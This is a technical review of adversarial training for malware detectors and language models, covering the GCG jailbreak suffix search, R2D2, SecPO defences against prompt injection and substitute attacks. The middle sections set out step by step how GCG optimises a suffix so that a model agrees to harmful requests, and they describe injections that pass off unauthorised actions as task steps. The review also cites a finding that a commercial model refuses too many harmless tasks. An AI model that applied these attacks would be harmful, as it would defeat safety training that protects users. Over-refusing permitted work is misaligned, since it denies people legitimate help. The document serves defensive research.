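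But step size can't explain everything, because the outside attack also adds one feature per step. Against the one-bit-trained network, the one-bit attack succeeded 7.9% of the time and the outside attack 98.6%. Adding at most 50 features was therefore enough for nearly all the malware to evade this network, so the 7.9% mostly reflects the one-bit attack's weak search.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues set the outside attack apart because it follows the benign output instead of the loss. This difference should matter very little in a detector with two outputs. Let *p_b* be the probability the network gives to "benign" and *p_m* = 1 − *p_b* the probability it gives to "malware". The loss on a malicious program is −log *p_m*, so

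$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{p_m}\,\frac{\partial p_b}{\partial x_j}$$

The factor 1/*p_m* is the same for every feature. At any given vector, then, both attacks put the absent features in the same order.

The main remaining difference is that the outside attack considers only absent features, so it can't get stuck trying to remove one the program already has. This probably explains much of the gap, including on the ordinary network, where one-bit search succeeded 41.7% of the time and the outside attack 99.7%. Li and Li's results offer some support, because when they restricted both attacks to additions, the two had similar success rates against a network trained with random rounding (39.25% and 41.50% on one collection of apps, and 61.00% for both on another).

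Numerical precision may also contribute. When a network is almost certain that a program is malware, its loss is nearly flat, and the computer may round the gradient to zero. The outside attack in ALFA-group's code follows the logarithm of the benign output, which still has a clear slope then.

There is a similar doubt about the random rounding attack's low success rate against the network trained on it. In *On Visual Hallmarks of Robustness to Adversarial Malware*, Huang, Al-Dujaili and colleagues (2018) plotted each step of this attack on a malicious program. Against the hardened network, the loss rose during the search, but the features did not move far enough to pass the rounding thresholds, so rounding undid every change and the attack returned the original program. A low success rate therefore doesn't show that no added features could evade the detector.

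### Coverage

Al-Dujaili and colleagues also wanted a number that would indicate robustness during training, before anyone ran the attacks. They started from the idea of blind spots, which are regions of the feature space with no training examples. A search that produces more versions of each malicious program should leave fewer of them. For a search *A* they defined coverage as

$$\mathcal{N}_{BS}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{y\,\lvert S^{*}_{A}(x)\rvert}{2^{\,n(x)}}\right]$$

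where *S\*_A(x)* is the set of altered versions that the search finds during training and *n(x)* is the number of features the program lacks. The label *y* is 0 for benign programs, so only malware counts.

This fraction is very small in practice, because 150 passes through the data can produce at most 150 of a program's permitted versions. The researchers therefore reported a simpler ratio, the number of distinct malicious vectors used in training divided by the number used in ordinary training.

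They found that this ratio was associated with lower attack success rates. The table lists the ratio alongside the mean and highest success rates across the five attacks, both calculated from their results.

| Training | Coverage | Mean success rate (%) | Highest success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rounding | 4.0 | 12.1 | 35.0 |
| Many-bit | 3.5 | 28.9 | 68.4 |
| Fixed rounding | 2.6 | 32.3 | 99.2 |
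| Outside attack | 1.6 | 41.2 | 69.3 |
| One-bit | 1.0 | 79.5 | 99.5 |
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 88.1 | 99.7 |

The mean success rate never rises as coverage increases, but coverage is a less reliable guide to individual attacks. The network trained on the outside attack had a coverage of only 1.6 but resisted that attack better than any other network. One-bit training had the same coverage as ordinary training but cut the one-bit attack's success rate from 41.7% to 7.9%. Fixed-rounding training had higher coverage than training on the outside attack, but its highest attack success rate was much worse, which is the figure that matters if the attacker can choose the attack.

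One reason is that the ratio counts vectors regardless of where they are. A thousand versions far inside the region that the network already labels as malware would raise it as much as a thousand close to the boundary with benign programs. Both Al-Dujaili and colleagues and Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of coverage.

ALFA-group's released code raises a more basic problem. Before counting a vector, it converts the vector to text with NumPy, a numerical library. By default, NumPy shortens an array of this length to its first three and last three entries, and six yes/no features have only 64 combinations. Unless the researchers changed that setting for their experiments, the count ignored almost the whole vector, and the neat ordering in the table may be partly luck. With only six networks, the ordering would be weak evidence in any case.

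### A better search on the same features

Two of the SLEIPNIR researchers later organised a competition in which teams attacked and defended detectors using the same 22,761 features. Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues (2020) describe the contest and the winning method in *The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search*. They argue that a relaxed solution can have a very different loss from the vector it rounds to, and that changing one feature at a time is too slow because reaching a local optimum sometimes takes hundreds of changes.

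The search uses only valid vectors and varies how many features it changes at each step. It begins by changing the eight features with the largest derivatives, while keeping the program's original features. If the loss rises, it keeps the new vector and doubles the number of changes for the next step. Otherwise, it halves the number and tries again, stopping when a single change doesn't raise the loss. A second version then makes random jumps and searches again, in case there is a better solution elsewhere. A third restarts from randomly generated vectors that resemble benign programs but include the malware's own features.

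Verwer and colleagues trained a new network with random rounding and ran these attacks on it. The network missed 7.2% of unaltered malware and 8.0% under the random-rounding attack, much as in the original study. The basic version of the new search succeeded 42.4% of the time, the version with random jumps 63.6%, and the version with benign-like starts 61.7%. The version with benign-like starts succeeded even more often, 90.8% of the time, against a network trained with the many-bit search.

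Li and Li saw a similar pattern on Android. Their network trained with random rounding missed 2.75% of malware both without an attack and under the many-bit attack, but it missed far more under attacks that added one feature at a time.

The better search also improved training. When Verwer and colleagues trained a network against the version with random jumps, that attack succeeded 9.8% of the time, and the strongest attack in the comparison succeeded 16.0% of the time. The network missed 8.1% of malware without any attack, so the strongest attack roughly doubled its misses. This is a large improvement on random rounding, although the strongest attack came from the same family of searches as the one used in training.

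## How are language models trained against edited tokens?

Al-Dujaili and colleagues ran about 1.7 million searches to harden one malware detector, searching once for each of the 11,400 malicious programs in the training set on each of 150 passes. This was practical because the detector had only about seven million weights and each search took 50 gradient steps. A chatbot has billions of weights, and a good search for token edits takes thousands of runs of the model. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to shorten the searches, reuse their results or run them on a smaller model.

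### Character and synonym swaps (2017–2021)

Before chatbots, researchers trained text classifiers on edited text. Ebrahimi and colleagues, whose HotFlip method ranks character swaps by gradient, changed 20% of the characters in each article used to train a news classifier. They left out insertions and deletions, which shift every later character in the word and take much longer to generate. Training on random swaps hardly helped, since the test attack still succeeded 95.63% of the time. Training on the highest-ranked swaps worked much better and also cut the classifier's error on clean articles from 8.27% to 7.65%.

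Swapping whole words is harder because it can change the correct label, as when "good" becomes "bad" in a film review. Ebrahimi and colleagues applied strict rules about similarity and grammar, and could fool a review classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

*Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) lets an attack replace a word with any synonym, defined as a word close to the original in an embedding space adjusted to keep antonyms apart. The attack estimates the effect of each swap with the same first-order formula as HotFlip, makes the most promising one and recomputes the gradient. It repeats these steps until the classifier mislabels the text, changing at most a quarter of the words. Attacking 200 news articles took 29 seconds on one recurrent network, while a genetic algorithm that tests each swap on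 the classifier took 13 hours.

That speed let Wang and colleagues generate new attacks throughout training. They also penalised the classifier for giving different scores to a text and its altered version. On 200 news articles, the genetic algorithm cut an ordinary convolutional classifier's accuracy to 30.0%, while the hardened one stayed at 88.0%, or 75.0% when trained without the penalty. Accuracy on the full clean test set dropped only from 92.3% to 91.8%. The genetic algorithm doesn't use gradients, so a misleading gradient can't explain the result. But every attack in the comparison swapped synonyms, and most words have few of them, which leaves an attacker far fewer options than appending any tokens to a chatbot's prompt.

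### Greedy coordinate gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, to search that larger space. The attack appends a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request. It then edits the suffix to make the model more likely to open its reply with a phrase that agrees to help. If *x* is the request with its suffix and *t* is the agreeable opening, the attacker tries to lower

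$$L_{\mathrm{GCG}}(x) = -\log p_{\theta}(t \mid x)$$

where *p_θ* is the probability that the model gives to the opening. The suffix starts as arbitrary tokens, and each step of the search goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at every suffix position.
2. At each position, shortlist the tokens with the largest estimated fall in the loss.
3. Pick a position at random and a token at random from its shortlist, and make that single swap in a copy of the suffix. Repeat this to build a batch of candidates.
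4. Run the model on every candidate to get its true loss.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss, and start again from there.

In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the GCG search for 200 steps, shortlisting 256 tokens per position and building 100 candidates per step. The table compares this search with the one-bit search from malware detection.

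| | One-bit malware search | Greedy coordinate gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The unaltered program | The request with an arbitrary suffix |
| Gradient | One derivative per feature | One derivative per vocabulary token at each position |
| Shortlist | The single most promising feature | Many tokens per position, such as 256 |
| Candidates | None | A random batch of single swaps, such as 100 |
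| True loss checked before moving | No | Yes, for every candidate |
| Move | Flip the feature, then restore any original feature lost | Adopt the candidate with the lowest loss |

The main difference is that GCG checks the true loss of each swap in its batch before choosing one. Suppose that, by the gradient estimate, one token would lower the loss by 0.9 and another by 0.4, but the first would actually raise it by 0.3 and the second would lower it by 0.2. The one-bit search would make the first swap, while GCG would pick the second if both were in the batch. GCG is also less likely to get stuck, because it draws a new random batch at each step.

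The check can't help with a good token that the gradient ranks too low for the shortlist, because the model never runs on it. It also can't directly find two tokens that work only together, since each candidate changes one position, but the search can sometimes reach such a pair in two steps. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm in which the best candidate goes into the next round even if it is worse than the current suffix. The search can therefore take a step that makes the suffix slightly worse, which is necessary to solve the two-feature example from earlier.

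A low loss makes the agreeable opening likely, but the rest of the reply may still be harmless. When Tan and colleagues attacked a small Qwen model, 93.3% of the replies contained none of the usual refusal phrases, but a second language model classified only 62.6% as harmful.

### What one suffix costs

With the settings above, one suffix takes 200 gradient computations and 20,000 further runs of the model, so checking candidates takes up nearly all the computation. Tan and colleagues chose these settings to keep the computation manageable. Mazeika and colleagues report that generating one attack on a 7-billion-parameter model takes 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

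At 20 minutes per search, the 1.7 million searches used to harden one malware detector would take a single GPU about 65 years. Fine-tuning a chatbot requires far fewer examples, but 4,000 full searches would still take 1,333 GPU-hours.

Mazeika and colleagues credit Jain and colleagues (2023) with pointing out, in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, that such attacks take too much computation to run during fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues instead trained on a fixed set of harmful prompts, without searching for attacks on the model during training, and got negative results.

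### R2D2 and the persistent pool

Mazeika and colleagues reduced the computation needed for the search by saving its results. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts, each meant to make the model begin its reply with a particular agreeable opening. For each update, the training program picks eight prompts from the pool, improves them with five GCG steps against the current model, trains the model on them and returns them to the pool. The next time it picks one of those prompts, the search continues from where it stopped. One update changes the model only a little, so an old attack is usually a better starting point than a random suffix.

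Training on each prompt uses two losses:

$$L_{\mathrm{away}} = -\log\big(1 - p_{\theta}(t \mid x)\big), \qquad L_{\mathrm{toward}} = -\log p_{\theta}(r \mid x)$$

The first loss makes the model less likely to begin with the agreeable opening *t*, and the second makes it more likely to give a fixed refusal *r*. A third loss, on ordinary conversations, helps keep the model useful. Every 50 updates, the program resets a fifth of the pool of attacks to keep them varied.

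The full run made 500 updates and took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. It used 4,000 prompts in total, counting repeats, so a full search for each would have taken about ten times as long. The shorter run used a weaker search. An average prompt got about 11 GCG steps between resets, and one that was never reset got about 111, spread over many versions of the model.

Mazeika and colleagues trained the R2D2 model from Mistral 7B, a model without chat training, and compared it with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base. GCG succeeded 69.5% of the time against Zephyr and 5.5% against R2D2. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of R2D2, because Zephyr's developers hadn't trained it to refuse harmful requests, and it complied with about 65% of them without any attack. Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta did train to refuse, is a better comparison. GCG succeeded against it 32.5%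 of the time, still far more often than against R2D2.

The R2D2 model complied with 14.2% of harmful requests sent without an attack, but only 5.5% of those with an optimized suffix. The gap was widest for requests that came with a supporting passage of text, where the rates were 48.0% and 21.0%. The model had probably learned, in part, to refuse prompts that look like GCG's output. Unlike SLEIPNIR, R2D2 doesn't check whether the original input has a higher loss than the altered one, so its training can miss plain requests that have a higher loss than their attacked versions.

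Attacks that reword the request in fluent language also succeeded much more often than GCG. PAIR, in which an attacking language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, succeeded 48.0% of the time, and a related method, TAP, succeeded 60.8%.

The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of knowledge and conversation, and Mistral 7B Instruct scored 6.5. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the adversarial training preserved general performance. Half a point is a noticeable loss, but the models also differ in other ways, so it's hard to say how much of it the training caused.

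He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, later tested a version of R2D2 on models that sort film reviews into positive and negative. GCG succeeded at least 97% of the time before training. Afterwards it succeeded 58% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, 35% on Qwen 2.5 3B and 19% on Pythia 1.4B. They note that more rounds of training might have helped. Training on a pool of saved attacks can therefore leave a model quite vulnerable even to the attack used in training. These results don't cover the original chat model, which other researchers re-tested with stronger attacks.

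### More compute and larger models

He and colleagues took the version they tested from Howe and colleagues, who used it to study how robustness changes with compute. In each round, Howe and colleagues used GCG to attack the current model on 200 new examples, added the results to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. Unlike R2D2, which keeps improving the attacks in its pool, this method leaves old attacks unchanged, so part of each round resembles adversarial retraining.

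Howe and colleagues trained classifiers with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters against attacks that append ten tokens to the input. On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute overall because each round required much more.

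Without adversarial training, a larger model was not reliably safer. On film reviews, GCG succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, a fiftyfold increase in size made the attack more successful. Mazeika and colleagues also found no link between size and robustness within families of chat models. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures the compute needed to break a model, reports results in line with those of Howe and colleagues. Tan and colleagues found that the attack success rate fell with size, from 62.6% to 39.9% to 4.0%, and suggested that larger models are harder to search. But each of their three models came from a different developer, so differences in safety training could explain the trend just as well.

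More compute helps attackers too. Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needs to maintain a 2% success rate as the defender uses more for training. For every model size they studied, when the defender doubled its compute, the attacker could maintain that rate by less than doubling its own. Larger models shifted this relationship in the defender's favour, and they suggest that defence might eventually take less compute than attack if the trend continues, though it would have to hold well beyond the sizes they tested. The comparison is also somewhat harsh on defenders, because it counts the attacker's compute for one input, while the defender trains once and protects the model on every input.

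### Training fewer weights and searching a smaller model

He and colleagues reduced the computation needed for both steps of adversarial training. During training, their method searches for harmful changes to the model's hidden states, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token, rather than editing the tokens themselves. This makes the search continuous. They then tested the trained models with real tokens.

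For the outer step, they froze the model and trained a small correction to the hidden state *h* of each token near the end of the prompt:

$$h' = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The matrix *R* selects a few directions in the hidden state *h*. The correction replaces the values along those directions with *Wh + b* and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. Only *R*, *W* and *b* change during training. On Llama 3.1 8B they total about half a million numbers, equal to 0.0066% of the model's parameter count.

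For the inner step, they ran the search on a surrogate, a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons removed from certain layers. To choose which neurons to keep, they multiplied each neuron's activation by the derivative of the loss with respect to it, which gives a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if the neuron were switched off. On Pythia 1.4B, GCG succeeded 33% of the time after training with this surrogate, but 95% of the time when the quarter was removed at random. Removing half the neurons by the same estimate raised the rate from 33% to 89%, because changes that worked on the surrogate no longer worked on the full model.

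Together, the two measures cut compute per training step by 29.6% on average, compared with training the whole model against the same kind of hidden-state search. They also cut peak memory by 57% to 74%, which may matter more to anyone with a limited number of GPUs. The models were less robust, however:

| GCG success rate (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97 | 99 | 97 |
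| Version of R2D2 | 58 | 35 | 19 |
| Hidden-state training, whole model | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| Small correction and surrogate | 15 | 26 | 33 |

On Qwen, random suffixes succeeded 38% of the time against the less compute-intensive method, more often than GCG. The random attack draws new suffixes until one works or its budget runs out. He and colleagues think these suffixes exploited a bias towards one of the two labels that GCG had not fully exposed. GCG's lower success rate may therefore partly reflect weaknesses in how it searches, as it did for the one-bit search.

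### Searching for fluent prompt injections

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains language models against prompt injection using a search that needs no gradients. Each training example pairs a user's request with data, such as a document, that contains an injected instruction. In each round, an attacking language model writes eight versions of the instruction, the model in training responds to each, and a judge model scores how fully the model obeyed it. The search keeps the best version and passes the judge's comments to the attacking model. After 30 rounds, the search has tried 240 versions, all in readable language.

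For Llama 3.1 8B, training on 19,157 examples took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours. GCG takes 20 minutes per attack on the older A100s, so making one attack per example would have taken more than 6,000 hours. The 288 GPU-hours understate the newer method's computation because they exclude the attacking model and the judge, which ran on Google's computers through a paid service. Chen and colleagues also tried a search in the embedding space, which was faster, but they did not find it effective.

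They also changed the training loss. Meta-SecAlign, the best earlier open defence, used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply over another while staying close to a reference model. Here the preferred reply *y_w* carries out the user's request, the rejected reply *y_l* follows the injected instruction, and the reference is the undefended model. But the undefended model tends to follow injected instructions, so DPO holds the new model close to the behaviour that training should remove.

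SecPO compares the new model with what the undefended model would do if the injection weren't there:

$$L_{\mathrm{SecPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_{\theta}(y_w \mid x_{\mathrm{inj}})}{\pi_{0}(y_w \mid x_{\mathrm{clean}})} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\theta}(y_l \mid x_{\mathrm{inj}})}{\pi_{0}(y_l \mid x_{\mathrm{clean}})}\right)$$

In this formula, *π_θ* gives the new model's probabilities, *π₀* gives the undefended model's, *σ* is the logistic function, and *β* is a constant that Chen and colleagues set to 0.1. The formula differs from DPO only in that *π₀* receives the clean input *x_clean* instead of the injected input *x_inj*.

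Under both losses, an example contributes the same gradient scaled by σ(−*m*), where *m* is the expression inside *σ* in the loss. Suppose an injection shifts the undefended model's log-odds by 50 towards the bad reply. With *β* = 0.1, this makes SecPO's *m* lower than DPO's by 5. Once training has raised DPO's *m* to 5, its factor is σ(−5), or about 0.7%, so the example barely affects DPO training any more. SecPO's *m* is still 0, so its factor is 50%. An injection that doesn't sway the undefended model gets the same factor under both losses. SecPO therefore gives more weight than DPO to injections that sway the undefended model.

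Chen and colleagues tested the models with three attacks they hadn't used in training. The genetic attack and TAP refine injections over up to 800 attempts, while PISmith trains a separate attacking model for each target and then makes ten attempts. An attack counts as successful if any attempt works.

| Model | Injections in training | Loss | Genetic (%) | TAP (%) | PISmith (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
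| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed templates | DPO | 89.1 | 84.6 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Searched | DPO | 29.2 | 31.9 | 23.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Searched | SecPO | 12.3 | 12.2 | 7.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Fixed templates | DPO | 93.7 | 90.1 | 94.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Searched, reused from Llama | DPO | 60.9 | 46.5 | 6.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Searched, reused from Llama | SecPO | 13.3 | 12.5 | 1.8 |

Both changes helped. The Llama model trained on fixed templates failed on only 1.8% of inputs with standard injections but on 89.1% under the genetic attack, which shows how misleading an easy test can be. In all three test attacks, as in the training search, a language model writes the injections, so the results are weaker evidence about other kinds of attack.

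Chen and colleagues trained the Qwen models for 7 hours on eight GPUs, using injections saved from the Llama run instead of optimizing new ones against Qwen. That is closer to adversarial retraining than to adversarial training. With the SecPO loss, it worked about as well as the Llama run. With DPO, the genetic attack succeeded 60.9% of the time against Qwen and 29.2% against Llama. Reusing old attacks may have caused the difference, or Qwen may be harder to protect. The cause is unclear because nobody trained both models both ways.

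The robustness extended to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, although the training data contained no such tasks. On AgentDojo, a test of tool use, the genetic attack succeeded in 8.8% of 80 cases against the SecPO version of Qwen and in 78.8% against the Meta-SecAlign version. SecPO barely changed the average score on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, which was 89.1%, compared with 88.9% for the undefended model. The attacks that still worked often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's own task. For example, one README file listed writing and running an unrelated program as a requirement for the tests to pass.

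### Deployed assistants

Outsiders know less about how companies train the assistants they sell. According to Mazeika and colleagues, Meta trained the Llama 2 chat models over several rounds of attacks written by people. Chen and colleagues report that companies have released only parts of their large-scale recipes for adversarial training against prompt injection. They consider it almost infeasible for anyone outside the leading companies to train an attacking model by reinforcement learning alongside the defended one.

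Test results for commercial models don't show how much adversarial training contributed to their robustness. On DTaP, a set of agent tasks with fixed injections, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.1% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 7.6% against the SecPO version of Qwen. Each model ran in different agent software, and GPT-5.5 has several other proprietary defences.

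Some of the apparent security may also come from refusing too much. Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% of the harmless tasks in AgentDyn, another agent test, while GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. The much smaller Qwen model completed 71.7%, both with and without SecPO. The researchers attribute much of Opus 5.0's shortfall to excessive refusals.

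## Can cheaper or unrealistic attacks stand in for real ones during training?

Searching for real attacks takes up most of the compute in adversarial training, so researchers often train on altered inputs that are easier to produce. Some of these inputs could never reach a deployed model. For example, a program can't import 0.3 of a function, and most points in a language model's embedding space don't correspond to any token. Training on such inputs is useful only if it also makes the model robust to attacks that people can carry out.

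Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether training on unrealistic attacks protects models against realistic ones in text, malware and network traffic. For each task, they trained one model on a realistic attack, which produces examples a real attacker could use, and another on an unrealistic attack. They then measured both models' accuracy under the realistic attack.

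### Misspellings, feature vectors and network traffic

For text, they trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews, tweets and news articles. The unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, finds the words that most affect the classifier's output and misspells them ("pKorly executed comedy"). The realistic one, TextFooler, replaces them with words of similar meaning ("faintly executed comedy"). A proofreading tool stopped 87.4% of the successful misspelling attacks but only 7.31% of the successful synonym attacks.

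Each classifier trained for one pass over clean text and four over altered text, with new alterations each pass. The tests used TextFooler and PWWS, a synonym attack not used in training.

| Accuracy under attack (%) | Test attack | Ordinary training | Trained on misspellings | Trained on synonym swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | TextFooler | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
| | PWWS | 12.22 | 19.57 | 27.51 |
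| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 |
| | PWWS | 18.45 | 28.01 | 44.95 |
| News | TextFooler | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 |
| | PWWS | 32.37 | 39.87 | 45.72 |

Training on misspellings helped in every case, but it gave only 12% to 56% of the improvement that training on synonym swaps gave. Training for 20 passes instead of five did not eliminate the difference.

The malware detector was a random forest that combined the votes of 100 decision trees and used 24,222 features of each Windows program. The realistic attack, AIMED, uses a genetic algorithm to modify the program file and runs each version in an isolated environment to check that it still works. This takes 45.3 seconds per example. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the search that Mądry and colleagues used on images, alters a feature vector in 0.002 seconds. For the 1,500 malicious programs used in retraining, AIMED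 would take about 19 hours and PGD three seconds.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also tried MoEvA2, a genetic search over feature vectors. One version followed rules about how features relate, such as that a program can't list more imported functions than its total number of imports. MoEvA2 took 36 seconds per example, so an unrealistic attack isn't necessarily fast.

| Malware retraining | Accuracy under AIMED (%) |
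|---|---|
| None | 76.25 |
| PGD vectors | 76.83 |
| MoEvA2 vectors, no rules | 75.35 |
| MoEvA2 vectors, with rules | 75.75 |
| AIMED files | 95.24 |

The gain from PGD is about six files in a test set of roughly 1,069. Using 6,000 examples instead of 1,500 made no noticeable difference for any of the unrealistic attacks.

In botnet detection, by contrast, training on an unrealistic attack did protect against a realistic one. A botnet is a network of infected computers under an attacker's control, and the detector looks for it in traffic statistics. The realistic attack, FENCE, keeps those statistics consistent. For example, if it adds packets, it also adds bytes. The unrealistic attack, PGD, ignores such rules, and none of its examples satisfied them. Training on PGD still raised accuracy under FENCE to 100% for all three botnets tested, from 0%, 84.85% and 70.84%. Training on FENCE did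 no better, and on one botnet it did much more damage to the detector's performance when not under attack.

This perfect score warrants some caution because FENCE searches by following the gradient, and such a search can fail by getting stuck, as the one-bit malware search did.

### Why did the substitute work in one case and not another?

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the results by the direction and size of the changes. For direction they use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For size they define a measure called aggressiveness:

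$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert}{\lVert x^{nn} - x \rVert}$$

Here *x* is the original input, *x̂* is the altered one, and *xⁿⁿ* is the nearest real example that the model correctly puts in the attacker's target class. A value of 1 means the altered input is as far from the original as that example is. For text, they calculated both measures from the classifier's internal representation of each sentence.

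| Task | Cosine similarity of the two attacks | Size, unrealistic attack | Size, realistic attack | Did the substitute work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Partly |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Partly |
| Botnet: Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Botnet: Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Yes |
| Botnet: Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | No |

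The failure on malware fits this explanation, but the other rows fit it less well. Text and botnets have about the same cosine similarity, yet training on misspellings helped only partly for text, while training on PGD worked completely for botnets. The size of the changes doesn't explain the difference either. The researchers call the botnet attacks similarly aggressive, but FENCE's changes were about four times as large as PGD's on two of the three botnets.

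Their more detailed observations are more convincing. PGD altered every botnet feature it was allowed to, but it altered the number of bytes sent from port 443, which carries encrypted web traffic, far more than any other. FENCE relied mainly on the same feature, so a detector that learned not to depend on it would resist both attacks. In text, the misspelled reviews clustered in a few areas of the classifier's internal space, while the synonym attacks spread much more widely.

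The malware measurements also have problems, because all three unrealistic attacks have the same mean cosine similarity to AIMED (0.39) and the same standard deviation, although PGD changes nearly every feature and MoEvA2 changes only a few that describe byte frequencies. The researchers may have compared the altered vectors instead of the changes. Since the unrealistic attacks barely move a program's vector, the vectors they produce would all look alike, and the 0.39 would mostly reflect how far AIMED moves the vector.

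The average size of AIMED's changes, 42.26, is doubtful too. The published standard deviations are 0 for AIMED and 629.34 for MoEvA2. MoEvA2's changes average 0.02 over 1,500 programs, so their sizes can't vary that much, and the two figures are probably swapped. If so, a few extreme files account for most of AIMED's average.

The three experiments also differ in ways unrelated to realism. The text and botnet models are neural networks that met new attacks throughout training, while the forest had only one round of adversarial retraining. A forest has no gradients, so the researchers ran PGD on a separate neural network and gave the resulting vectors to the forest. If the forest already classified those vectors correctly, it had little to learn from them. This can't be the whole explanation, because MoEvA2, which needs no gradients, also failed.

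The AIMED result may also look better than it is, because AIMED changed the same 266 features in every file. The retrained forest could have learned to recognise those changes instead of becoming better at detecting disguised malware.

From these results, Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic examples don't help on a small scale, they never will, whatever the budget. A fourfold increase in examples is weak evidence for "never", but the conclusion is sensible as practical advice because a small trial takes few resources.

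### Random synonym swaps

A synonym attack cannot produce a misspelling. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, tried a different shortcut, choosing valid synonym swaps at random. They allowed swaps in up to 10% of the words and filtered out any that changed a word's part of speech, altered the meaning or made the text sound unnatural.

They compared this with adversarial retraining and adversarial training, both using a search called BFF, which can return to an earlier version of the text when further swaps stop helping. They also tested FreeLB, an older method that alters embeddings instead of words. A text counts as robustly classified only if both BFF and TextFooler fail on it, even when each can run the model up to 2,000 times.

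| Training | Film-review sentences (%) | Full film reviews (%) | Yes/no questions (%) | Training time, full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5 | 41.2 | 50.0 | 1× |
| FreeLB | 82.1 | 62.5 | 55.8 | 1.8× |
| 12 random versions of each text | 84.2 | 60.1 | 63.0 | 11.5× |
| Retraining on BFF attacks | 84.6 | 54.3 | 62.3 | 60.0× |
| Worst of 1,000 random versions, chosen against the current model | 84.9 | 68.5 | 66.0 | 249.3× |
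| BFF throughout training | 85.3 | 78.9 | 68.7 | 270.7× |

Training on twelve random versions worked about as well as retraining on BFF attacks, or better, and took a fifth of the time on full reviews. For this reason, Ivgi and Berant call the common practice of retraining on searched attacks "misguided". Running the search throughout training still gave the best results on all three tasks, by a wide margin on full reviews.

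Random swaps may have done so well because each word has few synonyms. A full review has about 97 replaceable words with 3.6 synonyms each, or roughly 350 possible single swaps. Each random version can change about 24 words, so 12 versions can include up to 290 swaps. Training therefore covers a large share of the single swaps available to an attacker, but almost none of their combinations.

This wouldn't work for a suffix attack on a chatbot. A 20-token suffix offers about 640,000 choices of a single token at a single position, and a dozen random suffixes would include only 240 of them. Character swaps also give an attacker many more options than synonyms do, and training on random swaps hardly helped Ebrahimi and colleagues' news classifier.

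### Training in the embedding space

For chatbots, the usual substitute is a change to the embeddings. Xhonneux and colleagues let the attacker move the embedding of each token in a harmful request by a small distance, at most *ε*. They set *ε* to between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding. If *E(x)* is the list of embeddings for request *x*, and *h* is a harmful reply, the inner search looks for

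$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon}\ \log p_{\theta}\big(h \mid E(x) + \delta\big)$$

The search takes ten steps, and each one moves every number in *δ* by a fixed amount in the direction that makes the harmful reply more likely. The outer step then lowers

$$-\log p_{\theta}\big(r \mid E(x)+\delta^{*}\big)\ +\ \log p_{\theta}\big(h \mid E(x)+\delta^{*}\big)\ -\ \log p_{\theta}(y_u \mid x_u)$$

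averaged over the training data. As in R2D2, the three terms cover a refusal *r*, the harmful reply and an ordinary conversation, here with prompt *x_u* and reply *y_u*. Since the second term can fall without limit, Xhonneux and colleagues set cut-offs that keep training from pushing too far. They call the method CAT.

SLEIPNIR also used a continuous search, but it rounded the result to a valid vector of zeros and ones before training on it. CAT doesn't round, so the model trains on inputs that nobody can type, in the hope that it will also resist typed attacks.

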